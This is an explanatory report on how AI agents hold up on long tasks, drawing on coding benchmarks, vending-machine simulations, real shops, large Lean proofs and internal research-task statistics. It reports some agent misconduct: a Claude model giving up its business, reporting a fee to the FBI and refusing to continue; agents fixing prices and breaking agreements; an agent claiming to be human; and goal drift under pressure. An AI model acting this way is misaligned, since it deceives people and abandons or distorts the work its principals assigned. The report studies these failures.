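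When a later failure caused by earlier work could be traced to a single file, the agent had done too little in that earlier work about nine times as often as too much. In one chain of bug fixes, the developers' fix for an earlier bug changed five files, but the agent changed only the two named in the bug report. A later test then failed, even though the agent had correctly edited the right file for the later bug.

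Some of these failures may not be the agent's fault. The later tests depend on the code having developed as it did in the real project, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that an agent sometimes couldn't have inferred from the earlier bug report what those tests would require. A human programmer might have failed them for the same reason.

Most of the 22-point fall probably came from agents carrying on after a failed repair. Agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains when they started each repair from correct code, and in 17.0% when they worked on their own code. If the first figure is taken as the expected success rate, the horizon residual is only about 0.16 nats. A chain counts as a success only if every repair works, so it has already failed by the time an agent builds on a bad repair. Failures after that point still matter in practice, because people who use an agent to maintain software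 want the later bugs fixed even if it got the first one wrong.

*SWE-Milestone (2026)* tests agents on larger pieces of work, using 98 development milestones from seven software projects. Many of the milestones depend on earlier ones. Peng and colleagues report that agents score about 80% or more when they attempt each milestone separately from a correct starting point, but the best score for continuous work is 38.03%. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one agent's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

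This fall is bigger than the one in ChainSWE, but it is weaker evidence that a model's earlier steps make its later work worse. If each milestone had an 80% chance of success and also required three earlier ones to succeed, compounding alone would reduce its chance to 41%. Peng and colleagues point out that nobody has combined the separate scores along the milestones' actual dependencies, so it is unknown how much of the fall is due to compounding.

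### Failure to recover

Compounding error is much less harmful if an agent can repair its mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied recovery in 2,518 runs of agents doing software engineering, terminal-based computer work and bioinformatics. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run.

After that mistake, the agent completed the task in only 30.5% of runs. In 38.5%, the agent never acknowledged the error in its later reasoning, according to AI models that the researchers used as judges. Agents caught a mistake without an error message to prompt them in only about one run in seven.

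Recovery from mistakes seems to depend heavily on feedback. Software agents solved 72% of tasks after a first mistake, even though they usually overlooked it in their reasoning, because a failing test exposed the problem and a passing test confirmed the repair. Agents doing terminal work acknowledged their mistakes more often but solved only 19%. Nearly three quarters of the runs were terminal work, so the overall figure of 30.5% mostly reflects that setting. Rahman and colleagues describe the recovery results and the comparison between fields as directional.

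Their definition of a mistake may also make recovery look rarer than it is. It includes only steps that take the agent off every path to a solution, so it leaves out many small slips that an agent could easily correct. About 43% of failed runs had no single decisive mistake.

Mistakes also came in clusters. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps were wrong when the previous step was right, but 40.4% were wrong when the previous step was wrong. For terminal work, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. These differences are too large to fit the simplest version of compounding, in which every step has the same independent chance of failure. But they don't show that each mistake caused the next, because a difficult task produces more mistakes throughout, which would create clusters even if no mistake affected any other.

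### Long context and missing memory

Even an agent that has made no mistakes accumulates a long record of commands, file contents and error messages. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which web agents succeeded on 40% to 50% of tasks when the history was short, but on fewer than 10% of the same tasks when it was longer. Although the information they needed was still in the context window, the agents mostly lost track of the objective and got stuck in loops. In another study, software agents in long conversations reread files and repeated commands that had already failed, which made the record even longer.

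A larger context window would therefore not have been enough to prevent these failures. A large window is also not the same as memory. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, points out that an agent with an enormous window may still start each session knowing nothing about the last one.

Missing memory was not the main problem in ChainSWE. When Jin and colleagues carried the agent's conversation over from one bug to the next, its average success on its own code rose only from 36.5% to 36.9%. The conversation history didn't undo the damage to the code. Memory should matter most on work that lasts for many sessions, where an agent has to remember why it made a decision or which approach has already failed.

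### Remedies

**Compaction.** When the record becomes too long, many scaffolds compact it by replacing the older part with a summary. This saves space but can lose details the agent will need. In ChainSWE, having agents build on their own code instead of correct code reduced success by 33% when the scaffold kept the full record, and by 40% when it summarised the record after 50,000 tokens. Every model in the study had a context window of at least 200,000 tokens, so the summaries often replaced text that would still have fitted. The result is therefore a reason not to compact early, but weaker evidence on what to do when the window is full.

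Peng and colleagues report an even worse result on SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long software projects. None of the 71 runs with compaction succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. But runs that are going badly tend to last longer and fill the context window, so compaction may have been a sign of failure rather than its cause. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a more selective method called context folding, in which an agent opens a separate record for a subtask and keeps only a short summary when the subtask is done.

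Removing old text from a model's context helps when the text itself is the problem. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, models lasted longer when they could see only the most recent turns, because the latest total contained everything they needed. That is seldom true of real work. Zhao's restart from the midpoint also worked, but it required a midpoint that somebody had already checked. In ChainSWE, agents started work on each bug in a fresh conversation and still did badly, because the mistakes were in the files. An agent in that position needs to know which earlier version of the code was sound and restore it.

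**Notes and saved history.** Saved information helps some models much more than others. GPT-5.5's success on its own code in ChainSWE rose from 42.2% to 46.8% when it kept the earlier conversation, while the other six models gained little or nothing. The strongest example is GPT-6 Astra, which scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 with a scaffold that preserved its reasoning. Both setups kept the record automatically. An agent that writes its own notes has a harder task because it must also judge what will matter later.

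**Finding mistakes.** Sinha and colleagues got mixed results when they asked models to check their own work. Checking helped some models at first, but it filled their context windows sooner, and the reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Rahman and colleagues found that even strong models are poor at locating mistakes in other agents' runs. The best of six identified the exact first mistake in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs, though the models were often within a few steps of it.

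The researchers then trained a small model, Scout, on the annotated runs. Given several finished attempts at the same task, Scout picked the one most likely to be correct. The success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 was 90.2%, compared with 81.8% for single attempts by Claude Opus 4.6. The gain on SWE-bench Verified was smaller, from 75.6% to 78.0%. Choosing among attempts requires running all of them, about five per task on Terminal-Bench and three on SWE-bench, and it doesn't improve the individual runs. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a similar model could interrupt an agent just after its first mistake, which would be a more direct remedy.

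**Training.** Reinforcement learning appears to have helped most with long sequences of simple steps. When Sinha and colleagues asked models to add up many numbers in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 could add only a few without writing out its reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1, the version trained to reason, could add more than 100. R1 had both additional training and extra computation, so the comparison doesn't show how much the training alone helped.

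Training on long tasks is also inefficient if the only reward comes at the end, because a single pass or fail after 200 steps does little to show which step was wrong. Chen and colleagues found that researchers increasingly respond by rewarding individual steps. This requires a reliable way to judge each step, and Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that general-purpose models can't yet judge steps well.

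### Which causes have weakened

Self-conditioning has probably weakened the most, at least on simple tasks, because leading models now reason before they answer. A long but correct history also does less harm than it used to. In the biggest models that Sinha and colleagues tested in 2025, this harm had largely disappeared over 100 short turns, though these are much less demanding than a day's worth of tool outputs.

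Ordinary mistakes have become rarer too. In the single-turn version of the addition task, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. METR's time horizons have since grown several-fold. Ord noted that as models improved, their overall failure rate fell but the shape of the curve, k, hardly changed. This pattern would appear if models made fewer mistakes of every kind, without getting better at handling length in particular.

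Progress is less evident on damage that agents leave in their own work. Models that were better at fixing isolated bugs weren't consistently better at coping with their own earlier edits. The success rates of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both fell by more than 60% by the third bug, and nobody appears to have published the same comparison for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. In the most encouraging result, GPT-5.5 fixed 38% of third bugs when it kept its earlier conversation, up from 28% without it, but that was only half of the 76% it fixed when it started from correct code.

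## What happens when models run for days or weeks?

Results depend heavily on the type of work. Agents running simulated and real shops have made obvious business mistakes, and early models sometimes stopped working after one small misunderstanding. In mathematics, teams of agents have worked for weeks and produced computer-checked proofs tens of millions of lines long. The mathematical projects had precise goals and constant automatic checking, and people had already helped to divide the work into parts.

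### A simulated vending machine

Backlund and Petersson (2025), who founded the AI agent testing company Andon Labs, designed *Vending-Bench* to test agents on a job whose steps were all easy, so that failures would come from its length. In the simulation, the agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It finds wholesalers, orders goods by email and sets prices. A second agent stands in for a human worker and stocks the machine.

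Another model writes the suppliers' replies. A formula sets each day's sales according to price, weather, season, day of the week and the variety of products. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

A typical run used about 25 million tokens and took 5 to 10 hours of clock time, although it could cover months of simulated business. Each model had five runs, and one person played for five hours. These are some of the results from February 2025:

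| Player | Average final worth | Worst run | Share of run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average but increased its worth in only three of its five runs, and in its worst run it sold nothing. In its best run, it tracked how fast each product was selling and found that sales rose at weekends.

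Every model had runs that collapsed, usually after a trivial mistake about a delivery. A supplier's email would give an arrival date, and the agent would try to have the machine restocked that morning, which failed because the goods had not yet arrived. A person could have waited a few hours and tried again, but Sonnet, in its shortest run, announced that the business had closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. It then refused to continue and was still doing nothing when the run ended almost 700 messages later.

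In its worst run, o3-mini began describing its actions instead of calling the tools, and achieved nothing for about 1,300 messages. Models rarely recovered, but in one run Gemini 2.0 Flash resumed selling after more than 800 messages, when it reread an old email and noticed the date.

Backlund and Petersson checked whether these collapses were caused by the model's memory filling up. They had limited each model to the last 30,000 tokens of its history, far less than its context window could hold, and had given it notes and databases for anything older. Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after its history reached that limit, while Gemini 2.0 Pro's stopped 86 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with a 60,000-token limit did worse than those with a 10,000-token limit.

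This is good evidence that a growing context wasn't the only cause. It is weaker evidence against forgetting, because models start to lose old messages only once they reach the limit, and three of the nine stopped selling within a week after reaching it. The correlation is also very imprecise, because it is based on only nine averages of five runs each.

### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* puts a run at 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million output tokens. Epoch AI notes that the second version adds adversarial suppliers and delayed deliveries. Suppliers may also go out of business or send something worse than they advertised, and customers may demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, which Epoch AI says is averaged over five runs.

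A newer edition has several agents compete, each with its own vending machine. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 and finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The agents could email one another under pseudonyms and soon began to coordinate prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then undercut it.

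That balance is more than 20 times the starting money, so the best models no longer tend to give up after a late delivery. It is still well below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs calculated a good strategy could earn in a year with one machine. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because competition can take customers and price-fixing can raise margins. Andon Labs attributed the gap in 2025 more to weak analytical skill than to poor coherence.

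Newer models don't always do better. The news tracker Distill Intelligence reports that Claude Fable 5 underperformed and formed price-fixing cartels in most runs. You can't tell from a bank balance whether such a model lost track of its business or just negotiated badly. *AutoVend* (2026), a larger vending benchmark, notes that final results reveal little about why agents succeed or fail, so it also measures performance at each site and over time.

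### A real shop

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and that it claimed for a while to be a human in a blue blazer.

Andon Labs had similar trouble with its other real machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. The agents used their tools well and handled small tasks, but often put pleasing customers ahead of profit. One offered customers credits at its happy-hour price, which amounted to borrowing from them on terrible terms.

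The Decoder reported that the office shop was profitable by December 2025 and that weeks of losses had become rare. Anthropic had upgraded the model and reorganised the business. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive, setting targets and approving strategies. Because Anthropic changed several things at once, the improvement can't be credited to the newer model alone. People still handled deliveries, and according to The Decoder, the experiment had exposed deep flaws in the agents' autonomy.

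Andon Labs has since put agents called Luna and Mona in charge of physical shops. Distill Intelligence reports that Mona made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and closed business deals, but lost money on a publicity event. Sales alone don't show that the shop is profitable.

### The AI Village and Pokémon

The AI Village, which the nonprofit Sage started in April 2025, gives several agents a computer each and a group chat, and broadcasts what they do. The first four agents had to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as they could. They worked about two hours a day for roughly a month and raised about $2,000. Viewers could send them messages, so the agents didn't work entirely unaided. GPT-4o paused itself so often, for no clear reason, that the organisers replaced it.

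For the next goal, the agents had to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. They got 23 people to a park in San Francisco, where a human volunteer hosted the event. Later models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, were noticeably more effective. But the organisers keep changing the goals, so the Village is more useful for identifying kinds of failure than for measuring progress.

Runs of a game are easier to compare because the goal stays the same. In February 2025 Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing *Pokémon Red*, a game that takes most people a few dozen hours. An earlier Claude model had failed to leave the house where the game begins. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won several badges, which mark progress through the game, but it once spent about three days trying to get out of a cave.

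Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the nearly identical *Pokémon Blue* in May 2025, after about 813 hours. The independent engineer who ran it improved the scaffold during the run, and a second run with the finished scaffold took about half as long. According to Google's report on the model, false statements got into the agent's written list of goals, and it then pursued things that didn't exist in the game. That August, GPT-5 finished *Pokémon Red* in 6,470 steps, compared with 18,184 for OpenAI's earlier model o3.

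That is a large improvement, but Pokémon is an unusually forgiving test because a player who loses a battle can nearly always try again and pays no daily fee. The scaffolds also provided different amounts of help with maps and puzzles, so the results for Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 are weak evidence of which model played best.

### Goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given. Chen and colleagues define coherence as acting consistently with a single evolving picture of the goal and the plan, and they treat goal drift as one way of losing it.

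Some failures in long runs are not drift. When Sonnet closed its vending business, it abandoned its goal abruptly because of a false belief about a delivery. Claudius's discounts are harder to classify. They would be drift if it priced goods sensibly at first and became more generous over several weeks. But it may have been too eager to please from the first day, in which case the length of the run didn't cause the discounts.

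Measuring drift therefore requires a record of behaviour over time and something to compare it with. A simple score is

d(t) = 1 − a(t) / a₀

where a(t) is the share of the agent's actions that serve the assigned goal at time t, and a₀ is the share in a control run without competing pressure. If 90% of an agent's trades serve the goal in the control run but only 60% do late in the real run, d is about 0.33. The score works only if the tester can tell which goal each action serves, which is easy for share trades but much harder for a shopkeeper's emails.

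In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested agents in simulated share trading. They gave each agent a goal in its instructions, then put it under pressure to pursue a different one. The best agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a suitable scaffold, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat earlier patterns as the context got longer.

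*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that newer models mostly resisted this kind of pressure. But many drifted when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, with its history in their context. This could matter for teams of agents, which constantly pick up one another's unfinished work. These experiments can't rule out slower drift over days or weeks, because 100,000 tokens is less than 1% of a Vending-Bench run.

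### Two very large proofs

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, Claude agents formalised the proof, meaning they rewrote it in Lean in enough detail for a computer to check every step. In October, Axiom Math's agents formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages.

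| Project | Time | Agents | Lean code | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, August 2026 | 11 days | Dozens | 13 million lines | The goal and occasional priorities |
| Fermat again, reported November 2026 | 28.7 hours | 1,000 | About a seventh as much | 60 statements to prove, 47 proved lemmas |
| Finite simple groups, October 2026 | 24 days | Dozens | 43.1 million lines | A blueprint and continuing direction |

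Anthropic says that in the first attempts at the Fermat project, the agents quickly lost track of what had been done and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, a platform that Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng had designed with colleagues at Columbia University.

DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) describes a platform that keeps a graph linking each statement to the smaller statements its proof depends on. An agent can look up which statements are ready to prove, work on one, and submit a proof for Lean to check. Once Lean accepts it, other agents can use the result without reading the proof. The paper reports that before the platform, agents had lost track of these dependencies and duplicated work.

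Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that a small team started the run and that people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. Peng occasionally set priorities, with instructions such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". The agents also had a great deal of published mathematics to follow. They used a simplified version of Wiles's argument and adapted 106 files from earlier human-led projects.

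The run's log records many mistakes that agents caught before they spread. Agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and they found several false ones. On the ninth day, they found a false statement, corrected it and finished that whole branch of the proof in under three hours. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma and another found a counterexample. The agents were poor at predicting their own progress. In their shared plan on the fifth morning, they allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, but they finished it that evening.

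*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes the later attempt. It used general-purpose tools and a shared database instead of Prove2Me, and nobody steered it. One lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers. The team used a third as many output tokens as the first team, but 59 of the 60 statements it received were intermediate milestones, so it didn't have to work out the overall approach by itself.

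People were much more involved at Axiom. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) says that engineers and mathematicians directed the agents throughout. The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, names 31 contributors and publishes the blueprint the agents received at the start. The system divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks, according to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026).

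The work exposed 34 notable problems in the published literature. The most serious was in a 1986 argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one part of the classification. Huxiu reports that a key claim in the argument was false, and that the system worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to prove a new theorem that filled the gap. The system therefore did more than transcribe existing proofs, though it had expert help at the hardest point.

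### Why the proofs held together

The contrast with the vending machines is partly due to the age of the models. The runs that collapsed worst used models from 2024 and early 2025, while the proofs used models from the second half of 2026. Claude Fable 5 is a fairer comparison, and it still did poorly in the vending simulation in the same year that a model comparable to Fable 5.1 formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, so the kind of work evidently matters too.

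Automatic checking probably matters most. Han (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that a slower effort on the classification, led from Tsinghua University, had formalised four major theorems in about seven months by August 2026, and that its longest chain of dependent results was 458 layers deep. An agent that got each layer right 99% of the time, and never noticed its mistakes, would get the whole chain right about 1% of the time. Lean rejects a faulty proof before other results can depend on it.

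The vending agents also got feedback. When restocking failed, the error message was accurate, but an agent could misinterpret it and lose money each day it acted on the wrong explanation. By contrast, when a proof is rejected, the agent loses only the computation and can try again from the same place. Business tasks rarely offer both a clear pass or fail and a way to retry from the same starting point.

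Lean can't check whether a statement means what people intended, so the agents reviewed one another's statements. Lean can also have bugs, and Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that let a bogus proof of the theorem pass. Anthropic had its own proof rechecked by two independent programs.

Mathematics is also unusually easy to split into separate parts. An agent can use a theorem knowing only its statement, whereas a shop's prices, stock and cash all affect one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) similarly found that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to deal with one another as long-lived peers with separate goals and no clear hierarchy.

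An 11-day project doesn't show that any one agent stayed coherent for 11 days, because the work was divided. The Tsinghua system comes closer to showing sustained coherence, since its longest single run lasted 9.17 days and required hundreds of compactions. The system kept a map of what it had proved and which approaches had failed, and it stopped and passed doubtful cases to people.

It is harder to say how much human direction contributed. The November run received none while it was under way, but people had already chosen its milestones. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the August result. The proof was already known, so the achievement was carrying out an enormous existing plan.

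Agents have also worked for days without a known proof to follow. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* reports an 88-hour run in September 2026. Outside mathematics, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini set 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a machine can run. They produced 100,000 lines of code that could build the Linux operating system's core, for $20,000 and without active human intervention. Somebody had set an exact goal in both cases, and none of these projects tested whether agents have the agency to choose worthwhile goals for themselves.

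### How much is one success worth?

A company that announces one spectacular run rarely says how many it tried. If a company attempts ten projects, each with a 10% chance of success, it has a 65% chance of at least one success. The announcement would be true, but someone who took that success as typical would greatly overestimate the agents' reliability.

This objection has limited force against the proofs, because anyone can check the Lean code, and failed attempts don't make it less correct. A finished proof shows that agents can produce one, but not how often they succeed or how much the failures cost. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed that its early attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed, but it didn't say how many there were. Martin reports that more than half of the 100-agent runs on a single shared machine had to be stopped or restarted because memory, storage or processing power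 ran out. These were equipment failures, but someone planning a similar project would still have to pay for them.

Agents have now succeeded at formalisation repeatedly, which is better evidence than a single success. Two companies have completed very large projects, and Anthropic's agents have proved Fermat's Last Theorem twice. In November 2026, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announced a formalisation of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Anthropic also reports a much smaller project, in which agents on three personal subscriptions formalised a theorem about sums of three primes in three days. It would be surprising if all of these were lucky exceptions, but they add little evidence that agents can do other kinds of work, such as running a shop.

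Selection can also make agents look worse than they are, because the strangest transcripts get the most attention. The email to the FBI came from one of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's five runs. On average, those runs ended with more than twice the human player's net worth, counting unsold stock, but only about as much cash. This is easy to see in Vending-Bench because it reports the average and the worst of a fixed number of runs. The AI Village and the real shops have no such figures, because each was run once under conditions that kept changing.

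## How much real work do agents finish without help?

In October 2026, agents at OpenAI finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without help. The best agent tested by July 2026 matched a professional's work on about one in six paid freelance projects. Both rates have risen quickly, but they are lower than METR's time horizons would lead one to expect. Part of that gap probably comes from different ways of measuring human time.

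### Research tasks at OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. Unlike announcements of one spectacular run, these estimates count failures too. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
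|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the 25% result as failing 75% of the time. That is probably too harsh, because the 75% presumably includes tasks that agents finished after a researcher stepped in.

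The difference is probably because a monitoring agent only has to notice that something has gone wrong, while inference code has to fit into a large existing system and run fast.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September, explains how the company judged success. It used an "agentic classifier", an AI system that sorts sessions by their outcome, and counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. This probably overstates the agents' success, since they tend to do best at work with a clear outcome. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the figures for March and October can be compared with each other but not with those in the September report.

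OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, which could by itself produce a large rise in overall success. For example, if agents' success rates stayed at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on inference tasks, overall success would rise from 25% to 46% if monitoring grew from none of the delegated work to about two fifths of it.

The figures could also understate the agents' improvement if tasks within each length band became harder. The September report found that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks. The doubling from 23% to 46% is therefore good evidence that researchers get more finished work out of agents, but weaker evidence of how much the models improved.

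The phrase "without intervention" is ambiguous too. In the six months before the September report, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Some of those interventions presumably rescued a failing attempt, but in other cases the researcher may only have changed the request or corrected something the agent would have noticed later.

### The "research intern"

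According to the September report, OpenAI had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

This claim is compatible with the November figures because the definition requires no minimum success rate and allows human direction. But the name suggests more independence than the definition requires. If agents finish 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, they very probably finish a smaller share of multi-day tasks.

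OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents useful anyway. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 of agent computation a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). People interviewed for the same report complained about "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgement.

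Changes in behaviour are more convincing evidence than spending or survey answers, because people can overestimate how much a tool helps them. According to the September report, several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI staff said agents were especially good at this kind of troubleshooting.

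### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models did worse on tasks from the company's employees than on METR's original suite, and that people disagree about what this means. In his November 2026 essay, Naam argues that the gap makes the best-known charts of AI progress badly misleading.

He compares 80% time horizons from two sources. One is internal data from OpenAI and from Google, which he takes from the model card (a developer's technical summary) for Gemini 4 Argon. The other is an extrapolation from benchmarks, which converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined scale for many tests, into a METR time horizon. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

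Naam's ratios imply these approximate 80% horizons:

| Source | 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| Google's internal work | 9 minutes |
| OpenAI's internal work | 12 minutes |
| Extrapolation from benchmarks, same models | 6 to 7 hours |
| Extrapolation from benchmarks, frontier on 1 September 2026 | 26.7 hours |

The OpenAI figure looks about right. A logistic curve like METR's, drawn through the two October success rates, reaches 80% at about 16 minutes and 50% at a little over two hours. This is a rough check because it uses only two points.

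Naam attributes the gap to automatic scoring, which favours clear-cut tasks and leaves out much of the messiness of real work. He also finds that the gap is growing. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. The forecasts in *AI 2027*, an influential scenario of rapid AI progress, are even further from the internal data, at more than 110 times either company's figure.

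### Three objections

Naam lists three objections to his comparison: ECI may be a poor measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he studied, and some of the internal tasks may be impossible.

The objection to ECI has some force, because METR's own measurements give a smaller gap. The extrapolation puts the frontier's *80%* horizon at 26.7 hours in September, but METR found in November that the best public models had *50%* horizons of up to 27 hours. The usual ratios between the two imply an 80% horizon of roughly two and a half to five hours. That is about 13 to 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, a comparison that assumes OpenAI's researchers were using models of similar strength. Using ECI therefore exaggerates the gap but doesn't explain all of it.

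Anthropic may well be ahead of OpenAI in some respects, but that wouldn't explain why OpenAI's models do worse on OpenAI's work than their benchmark scores suggest. A lead would matter more to a forecaster who wants to know what the best agents anywhere can do, but there is little public evidence on that question. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the figure isn't a rate of unaided success. The estimate also relies partly on ratings that Claude generated.

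For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic's agents do better on everyday work, and Naam criticises the company for this.

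Impossible tasks are a more direct problem for the comparison. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to speed up code that already runs as fast as the hardware allows. METR removes or repairs faulty tasks when it finds them, but nobody screens the tasks in a researcher's daily work this way.

If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks at every length were impossible, excluding them would raise the rough curve's 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 44. Half of all tasks would have to be impossible for it to reach four and a half hours. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a good part of the gap, but probably not most of it. To find out how much they explain, OpenAI could ask its researchers to attempt a random sample of the tasks that agents failed.

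### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests agents on work that somebody has already paid for. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety developed it with Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the RLI contains 240 projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, including architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. Professionals spent more than 6,000 hours on them, an average of at least 25 hours per project.

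An agent has to complete each project from start to finish. Human evaluators then compare the result with one that a paid professional produced. The main score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains. The best agent managed only 2.5% when the RLI appeared in October 2025. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives the results from July 2026:

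| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, in the Claude Cowork scaffold (previous leader) | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |

The top score rose more than sixfold in about nine months. Models released since July, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, would very likely score higher still.

Even so, 16.1% is low compared with METR's results. The average RLI project is nearly as long as the 27-hour software tasks on which November's best models had a 50% chance of success. The comparison is loose, because Fable 5 is an older model and a few very long projects may raise the average. The RLI also includes a lot of design, audio and video work, which METR's tasks don't cover.

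The automation rate gives no credit for partial work. An agent that produces nine tenths of a good animation scores the same as one that produces nothing, although a freelancer might be happy to finish the first agent's work. So agents with a low automation rate may still be useful to freelancers.

A high rate wouldn't show that agents could replace them either. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the RLI and two similar tests. They concluded that AI with better scores should be more useful in practice, but that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could automate a whole profession. For example, someone has already turned the client's needs into a written brief, which is a large part of the work in many jobs.

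### When people judge the result

Agents can score much lower when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do. In 2025, METR gave agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from open-source software projects. About 38% of the attempts passed the projects' automatic tests, but METR judged that none could be merged as it stood. The code often did what the task required but had too few tests of its own, poor documentation or untidy structure.

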